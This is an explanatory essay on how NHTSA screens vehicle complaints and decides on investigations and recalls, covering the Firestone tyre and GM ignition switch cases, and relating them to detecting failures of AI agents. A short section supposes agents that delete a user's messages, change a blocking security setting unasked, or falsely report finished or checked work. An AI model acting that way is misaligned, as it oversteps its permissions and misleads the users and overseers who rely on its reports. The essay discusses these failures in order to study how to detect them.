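# From user complaints to recalls: what vehicle defect investigation teaches about detecting misbehaving AI agents

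## How a driver's complaint can end in a recall

A vehicle recall is a manufacturer's legally required notice to owners that their vehicles have a safety defect, together with a free remedy. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, supervises recalls and can order them. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, or defects office, looks for defects that manufacturers have missed or kept quiet about. Much of its information comes from drivers' complaints, of which there were 75,267 in 2019. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a guide for the general reader, the office has a little over 90 staff.

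Suppose the owner of a Jeep parks it, switches it off and comes back to find it on fire. Several Jeeps have caught fire while parked, and O'Neill (2026), in *US Ends Two-Year Investigation Into Jeep Fire Risks*, reported in October 2026 that NHTSA had closed its investigation of them. The owner can file a complaint, called a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire, through NHTSA's website or hotline. It describes in the owner's own words what the vehicle did, and includes the vehicle's identification number and perhaps photographs, a repair order or the fire brigade's report. People can also file anonymously or about a vehicle they don't own, though an anonymous complaint is less useful because investigators cannot call back with questions. NHTSA removes personal details and posts every complaint online.

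### The four stages

The defects office divides its work into data collection, data review, investigation and recall management. In the first stage, the complaint is one of more than 6,000 that arrive in an average month. A separate division covers each group of manufacturers, and staff in the division that covers Jeep read the day's Jeep complaints. They also have material that manufacturers must submit, and they look at lawsuits, news reports, recalls abroad and social media. NHTSA warns that anonymous posts may be of limited use because nobody can verify them.

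In data review, NHTSA first discards complaints that don't concern safety, such as one about seat upholstery, or don't concern the car, such as one about a pothole. In 2019, 32,482 complaints, about 43 per cent, raised an issue that needed a closer look, as a fire in a parked car would. Investigators then gather related complaints, search insurance records and vehicle auction sites for further cases, and use a table called a risk matrix to weigh the hazard's severity against its frequency. NHTSA sets no minimum number of reports for opening an investigation. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress in 2000 that the agency had opened investigations on as little as one complaint.

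If the evidence looks sufficient, the office opens a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an investigation. An investigator writes a public summary of the suspected problem and sends the manufacturer a letter asking for technical documents and for every related claim, complaint and incident in its files. This may be the most useful step for the Jeep owner, since other owners may have reported the same problem only to the dealer. *Nearly 262,000 Jeep SUVs face federal review over potential brake assist failure* (Miller, 2026) described a similar new case in early December 2026, in which NHTSA was investigating 2023 Jeep Grand Cherokees after complaints of possible brake booster failures.

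If the manufacturer's answers leave the matter open, the office can move to an engineering analysis, the second and deeper stage. Investigators may then write to rival manufacturers for comparison, inspect vehicles, or test parts at NHTSA's research centre. The office can upgrade an investigation after a modest number of reports. Mion (2026), in *Some older Ford vehicles pose 'unreasonable' safety risks, regulators warn*, reported that NHTSA had upgraded its investigation of 135,551 Ford Focus, Fiesta and EcoSport vehicles after 355 reports of timing belt failure, about one report for every 380 vehicles.

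If the analysis points to a defect and the manufacturer still does nothing, a panel of NHTSA experts reviews the findings, and the office may send a letter requesting a recall. The agency can then make a formal finding and order a recall, and the Department of Justice can go to court to enforce the order. Few cases get that far. Most investigations that find a problem end when the manufacturer files for a recall itself. If it files at NHTSA's urging, during or after an investigation, the agency calls this an influenced recall. If the evidence falls short, the office closes the case and may reopen it when new information turns up.

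### What the manufacturer owes

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a defect relates to safety when it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury if a crash happens. The defect may lie in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. NHTSA generally looks for a problem that may exist across a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture, so a manufacturer can be made to fix a wiring fault that runs through a model line, but generally not a single badly assembled car.

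The manufacturer has the first duty to act, even if no one in government has noticed the defect. It must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, that the defect existed. Without the words "should have known", a company could stay within the law by never looking at its own warranty claims. The report must explain how and when the company found the defect, which vehicles have it, what the danger is and how the company plans to fix it.

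That duty helps explain why recalls far outnumber formal investigations. In 2019 the defects office handled 966 recalls, covering 38.6 million vehicles and 14.4 million pieces of equipment, but counted only 88 formal investigations. NHTSA attributes this largely to regular meetings where its staff and manufacturers review the data together, so companies often recall before an investigation becomes necessary. This is the agency's own account, and outsiders can't tell from the low number of investigations whether the office is simply missing defects.

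The Jeep recall came while the federal investigation was still open. FCA US's *Statement* of June 2026 announced that the company, which makes Jeeps, would recall an estimated 1,076,999 Wranglers and Gladiators because an electrical connection in the power steering pump wiring could overheat and start a fire. The company credited an internal investigation. An outsider cannot easily tell how far a company in that position found the fault on its own and how far the agency's letters pushed it to look.

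Once the manufacturer has filed its report, recall management begins. The company has 60 days to write to owners. The letter, in an envelope marked as an important safety recall, must describe the defect, the danger, any precautions to take in the meantime and how to get a free repair. If parts are not ready, the company writes once to warn owners and again when the repair is available. It then reports to NHTSA for at least six quarters on how many vehicles it has repaired. Owners are not required to get the repair, and some never bring their vehicles in.

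### Firestone and the TREAD Act

Until 2000, the defects office depended heavily on what owners chose to send it. Manufacturers did not have to routinely report injury claims or lawsuits, so a company could have hundreds of accounts of the same failure while the government had only a handful, as roughly happened with Firestone tyres.

In June and July 1998, claims staff around the country made four calls to the head office of State Farm, the largest American car insurer, each about a Firestone ATX tyre whose tread had separated. Samuel Boyden, a research administrator there, searched earlier records and found 21 such reports, 14 of them involving Ford Explorers, a popular sport utility vehicle. Two people had died. He saw no similar trend with any other tyre, and on 22 July he e-mailed NHTSA.

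Boyden got no reply. In testimony published by the House Committee on Commerce (2001), he said he raised the tyres again by telephone in the summer of 1999 and once more that December, by which time he had passed on 66 cases in all. He and the agency exchanged information on about 150 investigations a year, and he supposed that somebody had looked at the tyres and found the numbers too small. Another obstacle he mentioned was that State Farm removed its customers' names and vehicle numbers before sharing anything, and he did not think such reports went into NHTSA's public database.

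NHTSA's own records gave little cause for alarm. Rothberg, Bass and Thompson (2001) noted in *Firestone Tire Recall*, a briefing for Congress, that the agency had recorded 46 reports of failure between 1991 and 1999, or about one per million of the roughly 47 million tyres sold. Firestone had much more evidence. Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House hearing, counted some 1,800 claims against the company for injury or damage since 1992. Firestone had not shared these with NHTSA, which had apparently not asked for them. Ford had begun replacing the tyres on Explorers in Saudi Arabia in 1999. According to a memo that Tauzin read out, Firestone's lawyers had reservations about notifying customers there, partly because they thought the US Department of Transportation would then have to be told.

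In February 2000 a Houston television station, KHOU, reported on the crashes, and viewers began to phone NHTSA. The agency opened an investigation on 2 May and suggested a recall to Firestone on 4 August. Five days later the company announced one covering 14.4 million tyres, of which perhaps 6.5 million were still in use. By January 2001 the agency had about 4,300 complaints, some of them possibly duplicates, and knew of reports of 148 deaths and more than 500 injuries. Most of those complaints reached NHTSA only after the publicity, so for most of the decade the count was low because few people had thought to report, and it was a poor measure of how often the tyres failed. NHTSA kept investigating after the recall, and in its engineering analysis it reached an initial decision that certain Wilderness AT tyres, another Firestone model, had a safety defect when fitted to sport utility vehicles.

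Congress responded within months with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. According to Rothberg and colleagues, the act raised the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations from $925,000 to $15 million and added criminal penalties of up to 15 years in prison in some circumstances. It also required the Department of Transportation to create a system of early warning reports, which NHTSA did through its 2002 rule, *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects*.

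Under that system, manufacturers send NHTSA regular data on deaths, injuries, property damage, warranty claims, customer complaints and field reports, which are accounts of failures from their own staff and dealers. Larger manufacturers report every quarter. Reports of deaths and injuries include details of each incident, but warranty claims and customer complaints are reported only as totals for each component. If steering claims jump for one model, a statistician in the defects office may have to write to the company to find out what happened. Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA within five working days about safety recalls and other safety campaigns abroad that involve vehicles or equipment substantially similar to those they sell in the United States. This requirement covers replacement programmes like Ford's in Saudi Arabia.

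The Department of Transportation had asked for power to collect records from insurers as well, but the reporting duties that Rothberg and colleagues describe in the final Act fall on manufacturers. Boyden had no obligation to send the e-mail that was the earliest outside warning in the Firestone affair to reach the agency with a pattern already worked out.

### AI agents and who sees them fail

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as editing files or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. An agent asked to clear out an old mailbox can delete messages its user meant to keep. If a security setting blocks its task, an agent might change the setting without being asked to. It might also do half of a job and report that it finished.

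Users will notice some agent misbehaviour, much as a driver notices a stalled engine. Someone who finds a year of invoices missing from their mailbox has a reason to complain and a good idea of the cause. Other failures harm third parties. Someone who receives a message that an agent should never have sent may have no account with the developer, the company that built the agent, and may not realise that software wrote the message. The developer might find the episode in its logs, if it keeps logs and somebody looks for that kind of event. Some failures go unnoticed by everyone. If an agent falsely reports that it has checked a set of figures, and the figures look plausible, the user has no reason to complain and the developer may have no reason to investigate.

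The Firestone case is a reason to doubt that complaints alone would reveal such failures. NHTSA had only 46 reports after nine years, even though a tyre that comes apart at speed is about as noticeable as a product failure gets, and much harder to miss than an agent's false report of success. Boyden told the House Committee on Commerce that people he spoke to did not know they could report to NHTSA, though the instructions were in their owner's manuals.

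In other respects, agents may be easier to investigate and fix than cars. An interaction with an agent can leave a transcript, such as a shared link, screenshot or log, whereas a fire in a Jeep may destroy most of the wiring that started it. The remedy can also be quicker. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can roll back the current model or feature to an earlier version, without writing to a million owners and waiting for them to book a repair.

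The defects office has spent decades using scattered complaints from drivers to make decisions about whole model lines. Some of its methods should work just as well on reports about AI agents, but others probably depend on things that only cars have, such as a part that an engineer can take out and test. The first thing to settle is which methods apply to agents. The second is what a set of reports about an agent would have to show before its developer should have to withdraw it.

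## How defect investigators screen complaints and decide what to investigate

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the defects office received 76,304 complaints and opened 38 investigations, according to NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*. In 2019, the year NHTSA chose to illustrate its process, the office received almost as many complaints and opened 37 investigations. Both periods had about one investigation for every 2,000 complaints.

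| | 2019 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 75,267 | 76,304 |
| Complaints that needed a closer look | 32,482 | – |
| Investigations opened | 37 | 38 |
| Recalls | 966 | 1,008 |

NHTSA counted 88 formal investigations for 2019, but that total probably includes cases still open from earlier years, since the same document reports 37 new ones.

Recalls outnumber new investigations by more than 25 to one, mostly because carmakers act on their own warranty claims, dealers' reports and failed production tests, often before NHTSA has seen any pattern of complaints. According to *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, a guide for car industry executives by the law firm Honigman, the vast majority of recalls start with little or no involvement from the agency. Also, 270 of the 997 recalls in 2025 concerned products that broke a specific federal safety standard, and NHTSA investigates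 those through an office separate from its defects office.

The recalls that NHTSA influences tend to be large. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), influenced recalls made up 12 per cent of recalls in 2025 but covered half of the vehicles and equipment recalled. Their share of recalls has varied widely, from 37 per cent in 2008 to 3 per cent in 2022. The count may understate the agency's influence because it excludes recalls that companies agree to at regular meetings with NHTSA before an investigation opens.

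### Who does the screening

The office's five investigative divisions and the two divisions that handle recalls and trend analysis grew from 54 staff in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of investigations hardly changed. The office opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations a year from 2015 to 2017, and 17 a year from 2018 to 2021. These findings come from *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2023).

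NHTSA as a whole has since shrunk. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) reported the departures in July 2025, and NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists 782 full-time equivalent staff in fiscal 2025 and 590 in 2026. The 2027 request falls to 544, but only because 59 posts would move to shared services elsewhere in the department. These totals include people who run road safety grants and write fuel economy rules, so we can't tell from them how many investigators left. The defects office opened only 5 investigations from April to June 2025, but 33 over the next three quarters.

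The office's staff call a suspected defect an "issue" and group all related complaints under it. Statisticians in the trends division use predictive models and time series analysis to look for outliers in manufacturers' early warning reports. Investigators read the complaints themselves, along with field reports and service bulletins, which are repair instructions that manufacturers send to dealers. In 2019 the office received more than 125,000 of these reports and bulletins, so complaints make up well under half of what its staff have to read.

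The investigator then gives the issue two scores, one from the risk matrix and one that ranks it against everything else under review. The division chief is supposed to check both. Candidates for investigation go to a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting, and the director of the office makes the final decision. An issue can also reach that meeting because it is of "high interest". The office had not defined the term when the auditors looked, but staff told them it might mean media attention or a connection with driver assistance systems.

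### The risk matrix

In 2020, NHTSA published a generic version of its risk matrix, which weighs frequency against severity. NHTSA's web page *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* still describes this approach. In the table below, frequency rises from level 1 to level 5.

| Severity level | Detectability | Likely injury | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None or poor | Severe or fatal | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
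| 4 | None or poor | Moderate | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 3 | Good or reasonable | Severe or fatal | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Good or reasonable | Moderate | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| 1 | Not considered | Minor | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Severe injuries are deaths and injuries that typically need hospital care or other significant treatment. Minor injuries are things like small cuts. Detectability depends on whether a typical driver or passenger would notice something wrong, such as a warning light, an odd noise or a change in how the car handles.

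The generic matrix gives no numbers for its five frequency levels. In practice, investigators use separate matrices for particular hazards, such as loss of steering, or components, such as brakes, each with its own definitions. Frequency is always a rate, so investigators have to adjust the number of incidents for exposure, meaning how many vehicles are in use and for how long.

Detectability strongly affects the result. For a potentially fatal fault at frequency level 2, the cell is green if drivers get a clear warning and red if they get none. A fault that causes moderate injuries without warning can even rank above one that can kill but gives notice. Detectability matters because a driver who hears the brakes grinding for a week can take the car to a garage, but has no such chance if the steering column suddenly comes apart on a bend. A hidden fault probably also produces few complaints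 until it hurts someone, although NHTSA does not give this as a reason.

The office closed one preliminary evaluation without further action partly because occupants could notice the defect. In some 2014 and 2015 Jeep Grand Cherokees and Dodge Durangos, a plastic guide for the front seat belt cracked in ordinary use and left the belt slack. A slack belt is dangerous in a crash, but an occupant can see and feel that it is loose. The office also cited a falling failure rate and the absence of injuries that it could attribute to the problem. In another case, an electrical fault in Freightliner trucks could have started a fire, but investigators closed the case because they had found only one report since 2010 and no crashes or injuries.

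Investigators count incidents together only if the incidents appear to share a common fault, which means the same or a similar part failed in the same way, under similar conditions, with a similar result. A shared symptom isn't enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of Honda and Acura vehicles whose engines shut off automatically at a stop and then failed to restart. It already had an open investigation of the same symptom in mostly the same vehicles, but it opened a second one because the new group seemed to have different root causes and to respond differently to repairs.

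### Why no number of complaints opens a case

Staff compare the number and severity of reports with how many vehicles the company built and how long they have been on the road, and don't wait for a minimum number of reports, according to NHTSA's booklet for owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*. Twenty reports of stalling would be alarming for a model that sold 5,000 but might mean very little for one that sold two million.

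The cases that NHTSA opened in November 2026 started from very different numbers of complaints and reports. The Honda analysis followed 701 complaints. A preliminary evaluation of burns from side airbags in Ford Explorers followed eight complaints and four death-and-injury reports from the manufacturer. The agency opened another after only five reports that the magnetic chest clip on a Chicco child seat had broken into small pieces. In at least one of those incidents, a child put a piece in their mouth.

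A fixed threshold would have to be low enough to include the chest clip and high enough to exclude every popular model with an ordinary share of dissatisfied owners. Honigman's lawyers similarly tell manufacturers that severe hazards need fewer occurrences to count as a defect, and that NHTSA sometimes looks at comparable vehicles to see whether the rate is higher than normal. Because the standard is flexible, outsiders have no simple way to check whether the office failed to open a case it should have opened.

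### Telling a defect from chance

Suppose a carmaker has 500,000 vehicles of one model on the road for a year. Comparable models draw 4 brake complaints per 100,000 vehicles a year. The base case, the number expected if there were no defect, is therefore 20 complaints, but NHTSA receives 35.

If complaints arrive independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. When 20 complaints are expected, the chance of exactly *k* is e⁻²⁰ × 20ᵏ / *k*!, where *k*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Adding up the chances for 35, 36, 37 and so on gives the chance of 35 or more complaints, which is about 0.0015, or 1 in 670. An investigator who was looking only at this vehicle model's brakes would have good reason to look further.

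However, an office that watches the whole fleet makes many such comparisons. Suppose it checks 1,000 pairs of a vehicle and a component, each with 20 expected complaints and no defect. On average, 1.5 pairs will reach 35 complaints by luck, and there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one will. A looser rule that flagged any count with less than a 1 in 20 chance of arising by luck could produce as many as 50 false alarms, each of which might take an investigator weeks to rule out.

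To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 1,000 pairs below 5 per cent, the office would have to raise its threshold from 35 complaints to 41, but it would then miss more real defects. If a defect had raised a model's true average to 35 complaints a year, the model would reach the old threshold in 52 per cent of years and the new one in only about 18 per cent. When a fault can kill, the office might reasonably prefer the lower threshold, despite the extra false alarms.

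All of this depends on the base case, which is an estimate. Owners of this model might simply complain more readily than owners of the comparison models. If the right figure were 25 expected complaints instead of 20, the chance of seeing 35 or more would rise from 1 in 670 to about 1 in 30. Complaints also don't arrive independently once a fault is in the news. For example, they surged after the television report on Firestone tyres. A high count is therefore a reason to look for a common fault, but it cannot establish one without other evidence.

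For AI agents, the base case could be easier for a developer to get than it is for cars, because the developer can count how many sessions its agent has run, which measures use more directly than years on the road. It could be harder for someone outside the company who collects users' posts, because they usually can't count sessions.

### Searching complaints by computer

NHTSA's 2020 account of its process describes statistical models for the manufacturers' data but does not mention using language models to read complaints. *SmarTxT* (Francis, Cates and Caldiera, 2022) reported that analysts at the defects office evaluated complaints manually and had no tool for finding past investigations similar to a current one. Without such a tool, it is hard to notice when a part from one supplier is failing in several makes of car, because each division covers different manufacturers. *A Check Engine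 Light for the Automotive Industry* (Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, 2026) still described the process as driven by experts and not designed as a continuous statistical warning system for the whole fleet.

Researchers have been trying to automate some of this work for more than a decade. Alan Abrahams and colleagues searched posts on car owners' forums for "smoke words", terms that occur much more often in posts about defects than in other posts. In a review of this research, Jones and colleagues credit them with showing that software can identify which component a post is about. Later work extended the idea to other industries and found that product-specific vocabulary was important, while sentiment, or how positive or negative a post sounds, was of limited use. This makes sense, because an owner can be angrier about a radio than about an engine that cut out on the motorway.

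Francis and colleagues built a tool for finding related service bulletins and recall records. They removed duplicates from almost 3 million service bulletin records from NHTSA's website, which left about 160,000, and added 190,000 recall records. One part of the tool sorts the records into topics according to which words tend to appear together. The other uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to convert each record into a list of numbers, so that records with similar meanings get similar numbers. An analyst can then pick one record and find those closest to it in meaning, even if they use different words or concern another make.

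This could help an investigator who already has a suspicion, but a list of similar records doesn't show whether their number is unusual. The tool has no labelled examples of right and wrong answers to learn from, so human experts had to judge its results. Francis and colleagues also tested it on bulletins and recall notices, which technicians and manufacturers write after someone has identified a problem. Complaints, by contrast, come from owners who often don't know which part failed.

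Jones and colleagues, who work at Georgetown University and a start-up called DrivePulse, used about 2 million complaint records from 1995 to October 2025 and nearly 25,000 posts from two repair forums. For each vehicle and component, they compared the volume of complaints over the previous year with a baseline for that component across all vehicles. They scored the difference, giving it more weight when it was based on more complaints, and flagged a vehicle only if its average score over 180 days was significantly above a set level. They merged flagged periods less than a year apart into one event.

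The method produced 15,490 events from complaints and only 321 from the forums. Half of the complaint events rested on eight complaints or fewer. The total is roughly 530 events a year, or about 14 for every investigation that the defects office now opens. Some of these may be defects that the office missed, others may be faults that annoy owners without endangering them, and some must be false alarms. Nobody has sorted them, so the method's accuracy is unknown. NHTSA's complaint database covers 6,248 models and 43 broad groups of components, which gives nearly 270,000 possible pairs to test, although most have few complaints or none.

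As a test, Jones and colleagues looked back at the 24 models in the 2014 General Motors ignition switch recalls. For 19 of them, the method had flagged an earlier event, on average more than seven years before the recall. This result is promising but weaker than it sounds, because the researchers counted any electrical-system event whose summary contained the word "ignition". Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, wrote the summaries, which can mention ignition for other reasons. A sample summary about stalling Ford Escapes, for instance, lists "ignition timing" as a possible cause, which is unrelated to a faulty switch. The researchers read all 37 candidate events and found none that they definitely had to exclude, but they acknowledged that some described broader electrical trouble.

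They also knew which defect they were looking for. An investigator in 2006 would have seen the same flag among hundreds of others, with no way of knowing which one mattered.

Other studies report high accuracy at predicting recalls, but Jones and colleagues are sceptical of them. Researchers often split their records at random into training and test sets. A model can then learn from complaints made in 2015 and be counted as having predicted a recall in 2014. A fair test would train the model only on records from before the period it has to predict.

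The same work found that the number of events in the category "other or unknown" has risen sharply since about 2015. Most of these events involve electronic modules, sensors, displays or software, often with several warnings at once and no identifiable mechanical cause. NHTSA's categories, like its definition of a common fault, work best when investigators can name the part that failed. They already fit modern cars less well than older ones, and they are even harder to apply to AI agents, which have no parts in that sense.

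### The 2023 audit

The defects office began reorganising in 2016 after a critical audit in 2015. When the inspector general's auditors returned, they found that staff often did not follow the new process.

Its own target is to finish a preliminary evaluation within 120 days and an engineering analysis within a year. The auditors drew a random sample of 27 cases of various kinds from 2018 and 2019, and 26 had missed their targets. The preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average and the engineering analyses for 1,001. In a smaller sample from 2021, seven of eight cases were late. The reasons staff gave included limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow exchanges with manufacturers, and the time managers needed to word rejections of the public's petitions tactfully.

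The scoring was also incomplete. Of 182 issues under review in September 2021, 41 per cent had no prioritisation score, including some that involved fires and fuel leaks. In 13 of 30 investigations, nobody had recorded a risk matrix score in the database meant for it. The auditors then picked the two issues with the highest priority scores in each of the five divisions. More than eight months later, five of the ten were still under review with no investigation open, and three of those five were red. The office defines a red issue as one that requires investigative action to resolve, but its procedures did not require anyone to open an investigation.

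The auditors also found problems with the meetings with manufacturers that NHTSA credits for much of its success. Investigators did not have to record what was discussed. In one case the office decided against an investigation because it understood from such discussions that the company would act soon. Four months later the company had done nothing and could not remember discussing the matter. In another case the office gave a manufacturer three months to get more vehicles repaired under a service bulletin, but had no standard for how many would be enough. It eventually opened an investigation anyway, and the recall came later than it could have.

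The auditors made 12 recommendations, and NHTSA fully accepted ten. One of those was to reconcile the risk matrix with the office's other procedures and give specific guidance on when to open an investigation. The agency rejected a proposal to adopt a consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers, saying its existing procedures and training were sufficient, but it agreed to start recording the outcomes of those negotiations.

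## The General Motors ignition switch, a defect missed for a decade

In 2003, NHTSA began to receive evidence about a faulty ignition switch in small General Motors (GM) cars. It never opened a defect investigation, and GM did not recall any cars for the fault until February 2014. The Secretary of Transportation then asked the inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT) to find out what the agency had known. The DOT Office of Inspector General reported its findings in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), the audit that preceded the defects office's reorganisation.

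When a car key is in the "run" position, the whole car has power. In "accessory", the engine is off but things like the radio still work. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models, the key turned too easily. A pothole or a knee against the key ring could move it out of "run" while the car was being driven, especially if the ring was heavy. The engine then cut out, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbags also lost power, so they did not inflate if the car crashed.

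NHTSA therefore received two sets of reports that looked unrelated. Some owners wrote that their cars stalled, and several had traced the problem to the key. Others wrote that their airbags had not opened in a crash, and few of them could have known what position the key was in at impact.

GM's first recall covered 619,122 cars, according to its consent order with NHTSA (2014). GM expanded the recall twice within two months, and by June 2015 had recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States because of the switch. By then, its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

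### What NHTSA had on file

Between January 2003 and the recall, the defects office received 9,266 complaints about the affected vehicles, covering every kind of problem. Only 72 mentioned an injury and three a death. GM also submitted about 15,600 field reports from outside its dealerships and about 2,000 reports of death and injury claims, about 90 of which involved at least one death. The auditors gave no total for the switch alone, so these numbers measure how much material the office had to search rather than how much of it pointed to the switch.

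Some of the reports were clear. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM. Her car had shut off three times while she was driving, and the dealer's service manager had reproduced the fault by hitting her keychain with his knee. She called it "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one". By the end of 2005, at least five owners had told NHTSA that the ignition or the key had caused their shutdowns.

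Five complaints among hundreds of thousands of cars sold were too few for any statistical test to pick out. They were valuable because the owners described the same cause.

### How the reports ended up in different categories

Manufacturers had to file their early warning reports under 24 broad codes, although NHTSA estimated that an average vehicle has over 15,000 components. NHTSA's contractors assigned codes to the complaints. All five records below involved a key that had moved out of "run", but each ended up in a different category.

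| Received | Record | What happened | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | Complaint about a Saturn Ion | Driver's knee hit the keys and the engine cut out, three times | "Unknown or other" and headlight switch |
| March 2005 | GM field report on a Cobalt | Driver's knee hit the key holder and the car stalled on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | GM service bulletin | Key turned by accident and electrical systems lost power | Steering |
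| May 2007 | GM field report on a Pontiac Solstice | Driver's knee hit the key ring and the ignition turned off, several times | Electrical |
| By June 2007 | GM report of a fatal Cobalt crash | Key was in "accessory" and the airbags did not open | None of the listed systems |

Some of these choices are defensible, since a stall does affect the engine and the fault is also electrical. The headlight code was wrong, because the contractors had a category for ignition switches. But even defensible codes can hide a pattern by splitting up the complaints. In the earlier example, a defect raised a model's brake complaints from an expected 20 to 35, which would happen by chance about once in 670 years. If the 15 extra complaints were spread evenly over three codes that normally drew 20 each, each code would have 25, a count that would occur by chance about one year in six.

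Owners made the problem worse by submitting mislabelled or vague complaints. The complaint form asked them to choose up to three affected parts from a list of 18, without defining any of them. The employee who first screened complaints estimated that 50 to 75 per cent named the wrong part, and that a quarter gave too little detail to show whether there was a safety problem. Naming the wrong part is an easy mistake, because a driver whose engine dies at 65 miles per hour will naturally report an engine fault. Owners also couldn't attach photographs or police reports, although another federal agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, accepted up to 25 files with a complaint.

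A developer that sorts reports about its AI agent by symptom could split reports of a single fault across categories in the same way. If an agent sometimes loses track of which folder it is working in, one user may report deleted files and another a wrong answer.

Manufacturers could also make their own reports less alarming. Staff at the defects office told the auditors that some companies avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead, which kept the incident out of the fire category. When a manufacturer asked how to code something, the office usually let the company decide. The office's director said it relied on the "honor system". NHTSA had the power to inspect companies' records but had never used it to check early warning reports. The office could also ask for the documents behind a company's totals, but its requests fell from an average of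 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014 as its workload grew.

One manufacturer, which the auditors did not name, left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports. For comparison, GM filed about 2,000 death and injury reports on all the ignition switch cars over 11 years. Two NHTSA employees had asked the unnamed manufacturer about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but NHTSA's defects office took no enforcement action until the manufacturer disclosed the omission in October 2014. A large maker of recreational vehicles failed to report for over ten years. The defects office noticed in 2004 but did nothing until 2014.

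### What the reviewers overlooked

NHTSA also received a document that identified the cause, so missing and mislabelled data cannot explain the whole failure. In February 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper completed a report on a fatal crash in a 2005 Cobalt. The trooper concluded that the key had apparently been in the "accessory" position when the car hit trees, and that this had prevented the airbags from deploying. The trooper had also searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about 2005 Cobalts that switched off while moving. In three, the owner mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or its chain.

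The trooper had connected the stalls to the airbags with one search of public complaints, a connection the defects office failed to make in the following seven years. GM sent the office the trooper's report in June 2007. Two of the office's employees, an early warning analyst and an airbag investigator, reviewed the file that year, but neither recorded the trooper's finding. The file also included data confirming the key's position from the car's event recorder, which stores a few seconds of information around a crash. The analyst's review omitted these data. The investigator noted them but concluded that the airbags had not deployed because of the long delay between the first and last impacts.

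NHTSA's own crash investigators had examined the same accident and suggested in April 2007 that the key might have moved just before the impact. The defects office said its staff had not reviewed their report.

*Response to NHTSA's "Path Forward"*, by Safety Research & Strategies, a vehicle safety consultancy, accused the agency's investigators of routinely rejecting findings from outside the agency or the industry. The office's treatment of the trooper's report fits that accusation. But the office also overlooked the work of NHTSA's own crash team, so distrust of outsiders can't be the full explanation. Ignorance was probably a bigger cause. Officials said they had been unsure when the airbags in these cars should deploy, and that before the recall they had not understood how dangerous the ignition fault was. Three screeners who covered airbags had no training in them. One had joined to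 review child seats and had no background in engineering or cars.

The office also read most complaints quickly. In 2014 one employee did the first screening of every complaint, about 330 each working day, and spent roughly half the day on other duties. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 44 seconds for each complaint. The employee forwarded about 10 per cent to eight advanced screeners and set aside the rest.

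If 30 owners complained about the same fault, an advanced screener might therefore see only three of their complaints. The screener could find the others by searching the full database, as the trooper did, but four of the eight advanced screeners said they did not do this consistently. An even smaller share of complaints about the ignition switch cars reached them. From 2013, when the office began to require notes on these reviews, until the recall, it received 926 complaints about these cars, and the first screener forwarded 27, or 3 per cent, perhaps because engine problems had a lower priority. Eleven of the 27 owners said their front airbags had failed to open. The advanced screeners took none of these complaints further, and closed them with the phrases "no actionable trend indicated" or "minimal hazard".

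The office ran five statistical tests meant to catch what human readers missed, four on the manufacturers' totals and one on the text of field reports. It had no consistent base case for the totals, so it could not tell a real trend in them from chance. The developer of one test said that the same data should always give the same result. Staff told the auditors that their results differed from run to run, and their managers did not see this as a problem. The people who interpreted the results had no training in statistics.

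In 2011 the office used early warning data to compare 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries. Drivers who die can't file complaints, and their families may well go to a lawyer instead of NHTSA. The agency then learns of the claim through the manufacturer. For this kind of fault, claims were probably a better guide than complaints. Without a baseline, however, the Cobalt's rank for deaths could mean that the car was dangerous or just that many of them were on the road.

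Some reports went unread because the program that analysed field reports could not open .docx files, the newer Microsoft Word format in which GM began to send most of its documents in 2012. Over the next year and a half, the office received 13 field reports about Cobalt airbags that may have been related to the switch. Staff read one of them before the recall, and they noticed only after the recall that the program had been skipping the others.

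### The proposal that NHTSA declined

Despite these weaknesses, the office did notice the Cobalt. In March 2007 an analyst reported a trend of airbags failing to open in the model, and staff met GM to discuss it but did not ask the company to follow up. That September a screener proposed a formal investigation of front airbags in 2005 and 2006 Cobalts and 2003 to 2005 Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. The screener did not mention the ignition switch in the proposal, but the supporting papers included an interview with a car owner who brought up the NHTSA crash report on the key's position.

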